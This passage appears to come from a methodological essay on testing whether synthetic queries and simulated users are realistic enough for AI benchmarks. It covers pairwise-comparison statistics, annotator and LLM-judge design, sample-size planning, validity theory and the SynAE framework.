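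A study with several sources of queries produces a win rate for each pairing, and statisticians have a standard way to combine them. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. Their model gives each source a positive number called its strength. If two sources have strengths x and y, the first wins with probability

P(first wins) = x / (x + y)

A source of strength 3 beats a source of strength 1 in 75% of pairs. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 give the same prediction.

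The model has no place for ties. Roger Davidson added one in 1970, with an extra number ν (the Greek letter nu) for how readily annotators declare them:

P(first wins) = x / (x + y + ν√(xy))

P(tie) = ν√(xy) / (x + y + ν√(xy))

When ν is 0, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Ties are most likely when the strengths are equal, and become less likely as the difference between them grows.

With only two sources, the estimate of x/y is wins divided by losses, and the estimate of ν is ties divided by √(wins × losses). MAPLE had 6 wins, 5 losses and 39 ties against human queries, so x/y is 6/5 = 1.2 and ν is 39/√30, or about 7.1.

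With three sources, we can check the model's predictions. Human queries beat the human-edited ones 13 to 7, a ratio of about 1.86. The model therefore predicts that MAPLE's queries will beat the edited ones by 1.2 × 1.86, or about 2.2 to 1. The actual count was 15 to 6, or 2.5 to 1, which is close enough for samples this small. A large mismatch might have meant that annotators were judging different pairings by different standards.

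Davidson's model fits the ties less well. It assumes a single ν, but ν is about 3.1 in both comparisons with edited queries and below 0.8 in both comparisons with direct model output. Once a difference became obvious, MAPLE's annotators chose ties less often than the model predicts. Anyone pooling all five comparisons would have to let ν vary.

The models also extend easily to other influences on the vote. In logarithms, the odds of a win become a sum:

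log(odds that the first wins) = log x − log y + p + c × (difference in length)

Here p measures the advantage of being shown first, and c measures the advantage of each extra word. The odds exclude ties. The researcher can then estimate how people would have voted if the queries had been the same length.

### Order, blinding, length and who the annotators are

The order of the two queries in a pair can matter a great deal, at least for models, as Menon's tests with Sonnet 4.5 showed. Wang and colleagues randomized the order to guard against this, but that is weak protection with only 20 pairs. About one time in nine, it will put the same kind of query, real or synthetic, first in at least 14 of them. If all five annotators received the same spreadsheet, as the questionnaire's wording suggests, any imbalance was the same for all of them. Putting each kind first in exactly half the pairs takes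 no extra effort and removes the problem.

Blinding can fail during a study even when the labels are hidden. A person who judges 120 sets in a row may notice recurring phrases. Chalkidis expected this with the templated prompts and wrote 20 versions of each filler to reduce repetition, but one of the three annotators still noticed the fillers. Giving each person fewer items probably works better than asking them to ignore what they have seen.

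Whether to control for query length depends on what people are asked to judge. A longer query may win on quality merely because it contains more, so the researcher should compare queries of similar length or adjust for it. When the question is realism, however, length is part of what people are judging. In Liu and colleagues' data, real users averaged 150 words per conversation, while the simulators based on ordinary chat models averaged 309 to 2,102. Matching on length would remove one of the clearest signs that those simulators are unrealistic.

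Annotators can know a subject without knowing its users. Wei and colleagues' annotators knew both, because they were researchers judging searches that researchers make. Chalkidis used a doctoral student with a background in philosophy and two postdoctoral researchers, one from law and one from computer science. All three worked on AI, but they were judging what the general public types. Genie's annotator, who had a master's degree, was wrong about Reddit 72% of the time. For a shop's chatbot, someone who reads customers' messages every day would be a better annotator than a professor of linguistics.

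### Rating queries one at a time

Pairwise comparison takes many judgments when there are many sources. The PQR study had six sources, including the real shoppers, which makes 15 possible pairings. At 50 comparisons per pairing, that would be 750 comparisons, whereas 50 ratings per source would be 300 ratings.

The disadvantage of ratings is that people use scales differently, so one person may give a 2 where another gives a 3. The PQR experts still agreed fairly well. Their average Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.5, higher than either kappa in the table at the start of this section. This doesn't show that ratings are more reliable than comparisons, because several of the generators produced plainly unrealistic queries, and annotators agree more easily when some items are obviously bad, as MAPLE's annotators did on its control.

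Average ratings can also hide how the individual ratings are distributed. Lu and colleagues report a mean and a standard deviation for each source. If the standard deviations describe individual ratings, these two numbers are enough to work out the share of each rating on a three-point scale. Real queries received about 83% threes, 2% twos and 15% ones, while PQR's received about 63%, 25% and 13%. The experts therefore gave real queries the lowest score at least as often as they gave it to PQR's, whose average is lower because they received more twos and fewer threes. Without the real queries, a developer might have taken PQR's 13% of ones as a serious fault in the generator.

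The gap of 0.19 between 2.69 and 2.50 has a standard error of between 0.08 and 0.14, depending on how closely the three experts' ratings of the same query agree. It is therefore unclear whether PQR's queries are less realistic than real ones.

Asking annotators to compare queries doesn't entirely remove the effect of their personal standards, since they also differ in how readily they call a tie. Comparison also doesn't always detect more than scoring items individually. Menon's judge separated synthetic transcripts from real ones perfectly when it scored them one at a time, but not when it compared them.

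Liu and colleagues have a more basic objection to judging items one by one. They argue that a verdict of "realistic" or "not realistic" is too coarse to show what is wrong, and that some faults exist only at the level of the whole set. Their framework, realsim, compares real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions, including the user's aims, feedback, emotions and length of messages. For feedback, they use the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of labels that would have to change to make two distributions identical. It was 45% for GPT-4o-mini with a generic persona and 7% for UserLM. (UserLM had an advantage, because it was trained on a collection that also supplied some of the real conversations.)

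Simulated users gave far more positive feedback than people did. Many people say thank you, so no annotator would reject a single conversation for it, but a set in which nearly every user says it is unrealistic. Pairwise comparison is no better at catching this than judging conversations one at a time, because the annotator still sees only two conversations at once.

### Language models as judges

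Models are much cheaper than people, and most annotators in larger studies are now models. In the PQR study, the three models' average ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.73. But the models rated GEPA more realistic than PQR, 3.81 to 3.66, while the experts rated PQR higher. The correlation can be high despite this disagreement because it can come mostly from agreement about the bad generators.

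In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the judge. They took 795 real conversations, summarized what each user wanted, and had a model play that user in a new conversation. A judge model then received the real and simulated versions in random order and judged which user sounded more human. It judged each pair three times, and a tie counted as half a win.

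The main experiments used Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge. A separate test kept GPT-4o as the simulated user and compared four judges. GPT-4o's win rate was close to or below 50% with Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and clearly above 50% with GPT-5 or GPT-4o. The choice of judge could therefore change whether a developer concludes that GPT-4o sounds more human than people do.

Two other scores also varied with the judge. Ratings of how closely the simulated user resembled the real one ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, and were highest when GPT-4o rated itself. The share of conversations that passed a yes-or-no test of realism was around 80% with some judges and 97% with others. Repeating the procedure with new random seeds changed very little, so each judge was consistent but their standards differed.

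Hathidara and colleagues conclude that changing the judge can also change how models rank. This test can't show that because it had only one simulated user, but it does suggest that GPT models may favor their own family. In another comparison, Claude 4 Sonnet was likewise among the top two simulated users when it was also the judge.

They included a control in which the judge compares a conversation with an exact copy of itself. It is less useful than it sounds. Because the order is random, even a judge that always picks the first conversation will score 50%. (The formula for rescaling the win rate with these controls also breaks down. If both controls come out at exactly 50%, as they should, it turns any raw score above 50% into 1 and any score below into 0. The main results use the unscaled win rate.)

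Pairing queries from two different real users would be more informative, since it would show how often judges call a tie when both queries are genuine. None of the human studies in the table did this, though it would have helped with all of them. We can't tell whether MAPLE's 78% tie rate is high or low without knowing how often the same annotators would call a tie between two human queries.

### How many pairs are enough

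Researchers planning a study to show equivalence within a margin, as described earlier for MAPLE, can score each pair +1 if the synthetic query wins, −1 if the real one wins and 0 for a tie. If there is no true difference and a share t of pairs are ties, the average score over n pairs has a standard error of √((1 − t)/n).

To show equivalence, the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors each way, must fit inside the margin d. An unlucky sample can push it out at either end. For an 80% chance of success we can allow a 10% risk at each end, which requires another 1.282 standard errors. So d must be at least 2.927 standard errors, and rearranging gives

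n ≈ (1 − t) × 8.56 / d²

| Share of ties | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,400 | 600 | 270 |
| 50% | 1,710 | 430 | 190 |
| 78% | 750 | 190 | 85 |

Halving the equivalence margin quadruples the number of pairs needed. By the same formula, MAPLE's 50 pairs could be expected to establish equivalence only within about 19 points. For SCAN, the margin is between 20 and 45 points, depending on how independent the five judgments of each pair are.

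These numbers apply only if the two sources are equal. If the real queries have a true lead of 3 points, a study with a 10-point margin and ties in half its pairs needs about 630 pairs instead of 430.

The formula also makes equivalence easier to show when there are more ties. An annotator who marked every pair "equal" would make the study look very precise. This is a good reason to include control pairs for which a tie is clearly wrong.

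The votes must also be independent, and votes by the same person are not. If the correlation between one annotator's votes is only 0.02 and ten annotators judge 45 pairs each, the design effect is 1 + 0.02 × 44, or 1.88, so the study needs nearly twice as many pairs as it would with independent votes. With 40 annotators judging about 13 pairs each, the design effect is roughly 1.25.

### A protocol for a set of 3,000 queries

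Suppose a shop has generated 3,000 queries to test its customer service assistant and has a log of real ones. It wants to know whether the generated queries are as realistic as real queries of the same type. The following plan would take 40 people about 15 minutes each. The figures assume that half the comparisons are ties and use the correlation of 0.02 just mentioned.

1. Before generating anything, set aside 1,000 real queries at random. The generator never sees them, and the only filtering removes private details and exact duplicates.

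2. Write down the question, the margin (10 points here) and the method of analysis before collecting any votes.

3. Compare the two sets as wholes, looking at topics, intents and lengths. Kucia and Gawlik point out that intents and lengths can be compared before launch without any annotation. If a common topic is missing, fix that first.

4. Draw 540 generated queries at random and match each with a reserved real query on the same topic and with the same intent, but not with its own source. Report how many had no match.

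5. Add 60 pairs of two real queries, to measure how often annotators tie when both are genuine. Add another 60 that pair a real query with an artificial one. Half of these should be obvious, and half should come from a weaker version of the generator.

6. Recruit people who know the shop's customers. Give each of them 20 judgments, for a total of 800. The 660 pairs use up most of these. Second opinions on 100 pairs measure agreement, and one repeated pair per person, with the order reversed, measures consistency.

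7. Ask only which message a customer would be more likely to send. The answers are the first, the second, equally likely, and can't tell. A separate box lets the annotator mark any message that no customer would send. Give no list of cues, and leave quality to a different group of people.

8. Show the generated query first in exactly half of the pairs. Leave the lengths as they are, but record them.

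9. Calculate the gap from the first judgment of each of the 540 pairs, with an interval that allows for votes by the same person. Report ties and "can't tell" separately, and use the Davidson model to check for effects of position and length. Publish every individual answer.

10. If annotators fail to reject the obvious controls, discard the study. If the 90% interval lies inside the margin, the shop can say that its generated queries are about as realistic as real ones of the same type. If the interval crosses the edge of the margin, the result is undecided, and the shop needs more pairs or a better generator.

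A pilot with 50 pairs is worth running first, because the share of ties is hard to guess. If it turns out to be 50% instead of 30%, the study needs about 40% more pairs.

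## The argument from annotators' preferences to a valid benchmark

If the interval in the shop's study lies inside the margin, the shop knows that its generated queries are about as realistic as real ones of the same type. It still doesn't know whether an assistant that answers 90% of the generated queries correctly will do as well with customers, or whether the higher-scoring of two assistants will also be better in use.

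Specialists in educational testing have studied this kind of gap for decades. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treats the interpretation of a test score as an argument from the score to a conclusion or decision. For example, a college might use an algebra test to decide which students can start calculus and which need a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the relevant algebra, and that the pass mark is set at the right level. It also assumes that the remedial course works, since otherwise there would be no point in sending students there, however accurate the test.

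Such an argument is only as strong as its weakest assumption, so Kane advises researchers to test the most doubtful ones first. More evidence for one that everyone already accepts adds little. Kane also warns against treating one kind of easily collected evidence as a complete answer.

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences that need support. In the shop's case, they would be:

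- Scoring: the marks reflect how good the assistant's answers were.
- Generalization: the score on these 3,000 queries stands for the score on other queries of the same kind.
- Extrapolation: the score reflects how the assistant performs with customers.
- Implications: the score justifies releasing the assistant.

A human comparison of queries mainly supports extrapolation, and only part of that.

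### Appearance, coverage and agreement with a standard

Bean and colleagues distinguish several kinds of validity, three of which matter here. Face validity is whether a test looks like a reasonable measure of what it is supposed to measure. Content validity is whether it covers all the important parts. Criterion validity is whether its results agree with an outside standard, such as how well systems serve actual users.

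A test can have one of these without the others. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of a thermometer. A rising column of mercury doesn't look like heat, but it tracks temperature better than a person's sense of touch does. A test can also look right and measure the wrong thing.

Annotators' votes are mostly evidence of face validity. Blinding and random order make the comparison more careful, but the annotators are still judging how queries look. Evidence about real use is less common. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

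How much evidence a developer needs depends on the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. Similarly, annotators' votes are much stronger evidence that people find the queries realistic than that the benchmark predicts which system users will prefer.

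### The argument in full

Developers seldom spell out how they get from the votes to the benchmark. The argument starts from the fact that annotators preferred the synthetic queries or saw no difference, and ends with the claim that scores on the benchmark show how systems perform in real use. It needs all of these premises:

1. The votes reflect realism or quality, and not merely polish or a stereotype of how people write.
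2. The pairs that annotators judged stand for the whole set.
3. If annotators found no difference, there is no important difference.
4. A set of realistic queries is a representative set.
5. A representative set produces the scores that real use would produce.
6. Real queries are the right standard.

Even if each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only 53%.

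### What the votes measure

People can judge how common a piece of text is, at least under good conditions. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to rate sentences from Reddit by how typical they were. The average of 20 people's ratings correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of how often each sentence appeared on the site.

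This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The researchers chose Reddit partly because crowdworkers know it well and its short comments range from very common to very rare. An annotator who compares two plausible queries has a harder task, and the studies described earlier used one to five people per item, not 20.

When people judge one property, another can also influence their ratings. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that people gave varied sets of responses low marks for diversity when the responses were poor. To address this, the researchers had people rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. The shop's plan does the opposite and gives the two questions to different people. Either approach might work for realism, and a small pilot could compare them.

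A query that annotators consider good is not necessarily a good test item. In the CondaQA and DROP study, researchers tended to prefer the valid generated items, but these were mostly easier for models.

### From twenty pairs to thousands of queries

Even if SCAN's 20 pairs were a random sample and none contained an absurd query, absurd queries could still make up 14% of the set, or more than 450 of the 3,343. At that rate, a sample of 20 would miss them all about one time in 20. If none of the 540 pairs in the shop's plan contained an absurd query, the same calculation would give about 17 out of 3,000.

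Small samples are an even bigger problem when a benchmark reports on narrow skills. At about a dozen tags per query, 20 queries can cover at most about 240 of the 2,082 tags for which Wang and colleagues wanted separate results. For most of the skills SCAN reports on, nobody compared a synthetic query with a real one. A developer who cares about a particular skill should sample extra pairs for that skill.

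### Differences that annotators can't see

A study with enough pairs can establish equivalence, but only for differences that annotators are able to notice.

Suppose a generator writes questions from web pages and repeats the page's exact title in a tenth of them. The questions look natural to annotators who haven't seen the pages. But a search system that matches keywords might find the right page for 95% of these questions, compared with 65% of the rest. Its overall score would rise by three points, which could move it past a competitor.

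Hashimoto and colleagues explain why human judgments can't rule this out. A judge who makes the best use of the available information can only improve with more of it. People's failure to separate two sources therefore gives an optimistic estimate of how similar the sources are. It can expose a bad generator, but it can't certify a good one. (A model trained on examples may separate them easily, as it did with the simulated shoppers.)

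Whether a difference is important depends on how much it changes the scores and how precise those scores are. Only 16.0% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which leaves many developers with no basis for saying what size of difference would matter.

### One realistic query, a thousand times

A library could test its assistant with a single query from its log, copied a thousand times:

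"what time do you close sunday"

If a library's evaluation set consisted of copies of one query about Sunday hours that a reader really sent, every query in it would be realistic. If a thousand annotators each compared a copy with another ordinary query from the log, every comparison could end in a tie. The set would still be useless, because an assistant that knew the Sunday hours would score 100%, one that didn't would score zero, and the library would learn nothing about how either handled renewals, fines or lost cards.

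Hashimoto and colleagues make the same point more generally. A judge who knows how people write, but not what the generator can produce, will do no better than chance against either a perfect generator or one that always produces the same human-sounding sentence.

Someone who knew the contents of both sources would have no such trouble. If the Sunday question makes up 1% of the library's real queries, the total variation distance between the test set and the log is 99%. Shown an equal mix of synthetic and real queries, this person could call every Sunday question synthetic and everything else real. They would be wrong only about the real Sunday questions, which are 0.5% of the mix.

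This can happen with actual generators too. Hashimoto and colleagues had a model write headlines for news stories, then adjusted it to favor more probable words. They measured similarity to human headlines on a scale from 0 (completely distinguishable) to 1 (indistinguishable). Based on human ratings alone, the adjustment raised similarity from 0.58 to 0.92. When their classifier also used the probability the model assigned to each headline, the adjustment lowered similarity from 0.53 to 0.26. Individual headlines had become more convincing, but the collection had become less varied. The models are old, but a developer who tells a modern one to write "typical" queries runs the same risk.

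Usually the problem is less extreme. The keyword queries that Hussain and Nielbo generated nearly matched the real ones in average length, and a five-word query from either set looks fine on its own. But 27.3% of the real queries had three words or fewer, compared with 11.1% of the keyword ones.

Generating more queries may not help. In Kucia and Gawlik's study, random samples of 165 synthetic questions already covered 93% of the topics in the full set. The remaining questions mostly added new pages rather than new things that students wanted to know. Kucia and Gawlik also measured the difference in topic mix between sets on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The synthetic set differed from the students' questions by 0.203, while a sample of 165 synthetic questions differed from the full synthetic set by only 0.016.

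Showing annotators many queries at once only partly solves the problem, because people in the 2020 diversity study struggled to judge sets of more than ten responses. It is more reliable to count topics and repeated phrases and to measure query lengths.

### The answer key

A benchmark also needs correct answers and a scoring method. An annotator who compares two queries sees neither, so the vote provides no evidence about the answers or the scoring method.

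Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which requires an answer to be identical to the one in the answer key. If the library's answer key has "5 pm," a system that answers "17:00" gets no credit. When the same language model writes the questions and the answers, its mistakes also enter the key. If 5% of the key's answers were wrong, a perfect system would score 95%, while a system that made the same mistakes could score 100%.

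The way search results are marked can greatly change a ranking. In the TREC search contest, the agreement between rankings from synthetic and real queries almost disappeared when only the passage used to generate each synthetic query counted as correct.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes how a test can be unfairly hard or easy. Difficult wording can lower the scores of people who know the subject but read poorly, and clues in the wording can raise the scores of people who don't know it. Annotators might notice difficult wording, but they are likely to miss a clue if they never try to answer the question.

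The direct check is to run several systems on both the synthetic and the real queries and compare the scores, but even a close match needs interpreting. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that measures of the same ability should agree with each other and be distinguishable from measures of other abilities. If a mathematics benchmark ranked the shop's candidate assistants in the same order as real customers' queries did, the shop's synthetic queries could also reproduce that order merely because some models are better at everything.

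### When better queries are worse samples

SCAN's annotators preferred the generated queries to the real ones on quality by 49 votes to 9. If the generated queries had been representative of what users send, they should have lost about as often as they won. The result is therefore evidence that they differ from real queries, even from those that had passed a quality filter.

The two standards conflict whenever users write badly. A synthetic query that states clearly what its source left vague is a better question but less representative of what users write. An assistant has to work out what people mean by vague questions, and a set of clear ones doesn't test that ability. Messick calls this kind of gap construct underrepresentation, which means the test is too narrow for what it is supposed to measure.

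Developers can assess a dataset's realism and usefulness separately. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) measures realism across a whole set of patient data, using features such as missing values and the mix of patients. It tracks how useful the data is for the task separately, as a constraint on changes to the data.

Real queries aren't a perfect standard either. Kucia and Gawlik suspect that some of their students wrote very short questions because they were tired of the survey. Users of a working system may have stopped asking for things it does badly, so its log may underrepresent those requests. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the standard used to validate a test is sometimes no more valid than the test itself. Early intelligence tests gained credibility by agreeing with teachers' judgments, but by 1955, if a child scored an IQ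 of 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, a psychologist would trust the score.

### Tests that don't need typical queries

The best defense of synthetic queries is that many tests aren't meant to imitate ordinary use. A test of a narrow skill needs clear questions about that skill, however rarely users ask them. A stress test, which looks for ways to make a system fail, needs unusual cases. Kucia and Gawlik similarly defend synthetic questions as a check that a system can find material anywhere in its collection. If a test copied their students' habits, about a quarter of its searchable questions would be about the academic calendar, and it might have no question about a page that one student urgently needs.

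Some realism still matters in a stress test. The experts who rated the shopping queries for Lu and colleagues gave the lowest mark to anything that looked like a command or a database query, which a shopper would be unlikely to type. If an assistant fails on a question shoppers might plausibly ask, even a rare one, the shop should fix the fault.

This reply holds for claims such as "the assistant can find any page in the handbook when someone asks clearly," "this model is better at XML tasks of this kind," and "a plausible question can make the assistant give bad advice." It doesn't hold for claims about how often users will get bad answers, how satisfied they will be, or which of two systems will serve them better overall. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an imperfect measure can still support a narrower claim, as long as the developer makes only that claim.

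For the protected claims, it may not matter much whether annotators prefer a synthetic query to a real one. The handbook test needs questions that are clear, correctly marked and spread across the pages, and reviewers can check this without seeing a real query. The comparison with real queries is relevant to a claim about typical use, but it isn't enough to support one.

### What a comparison does well

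Comparisons are good at catching crudely artificial queries. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?*, annotators preferred MAPLE's queries to direct model output in 88% of pairs. A developer whose queries lost that badly to real ones would know something was wrong before running any system on them.

Annotators' judgments are more informative when they are negative. If annotators keep saying that no user would send the synthetic queries, the developer has a reason to change the generator, regardless of the quality of the answer key. But the developer still has to check coverage and marking even when annotators find the queries realistic.

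Comparisons can also help a developer choose between generation methods. The same people judge both, so an annotator who is generous or quick to call a tie affects the two methods about equally. But a taste for polished writing favors a method that produces more of it. In the study of political prompts, people clearly ranked the generated prompts above the templated ones, although they disagreed a good deal with each other.

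Finally, annotators find faults that a developer can fix, such as the repeated fillers and unnamed wars in the political prompts. Writing a short reason for each vote takes little effort, and these reasons are often more useful than the win rate to the person fixing the generator.

### SynAE and the use of several checks

Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, offer a way to combine several checks. SynAE is for testing agents that call software tools, for example to search for tourist attractions. It compares a synthetic set with a real one and reports on three dimensions:

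- Validity is whether the recorded tool calls and answers do what the user asked.
- Fidelity is how closely the synthetic set resembles the real one, including whether agents get similar scores and rankings on both.
- Diversity is how varied the synthetic set is.

The researchers tested SynAE by damaging three existing benchmarks in known ways. In a milder version of the library example, they filled between 10% and 90% of a set with copies of one conversation. Precision, the share of synthetic items close to some real item, stayed near 100%. But as the copies increased, recall, the share of real items with a synthetic one nearby, fell for the agents' final answers, and so did diversity. Annotators who judge pairs are checking something like precision, and their judgments don't measure recall.

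In another experiment, the researchers hid random words in users' instructions and had a model fill in the blanks. Hiding more words made the set more diverse but less like the original. They conclude that no single measure is enough. The ranking of agents stayed much the same even when the pattern of tool calls changed. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only three agents and they clearly differed in size.

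They also started with a set of requests for tourist attractions that had a diversity score of 0.72. They removed 90% of the examples for half of the attraction types, then tried to restore the variety.

| Version | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set with examples removed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Keywords swapped in existing requests | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| New examples from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
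| New examples from Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| New examples from GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Swapping keywords was quick but caused contradictions. For example, a user might ask for sporting attractions, and the assistant would still offer museums or concerts. GPT-4o-mini's examples restored most of the variety without this problem.

The damaged set has perfect fidelity, apparently because the researchers measured fidelity against that same set. A developer whose real data is skewed could therefore get an excellent fidelity score by reproducing the skew. Each figure also averages several different measures. The "real" data came from benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show how well SynAE works with real users' requests.

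SynAE and human annotators would probably catch different faults. Someone comparing pairs of conversations could easily miss the shortage of sporting attractions, but would quickly notice an assistant offering museums to a user who had asked for sport.
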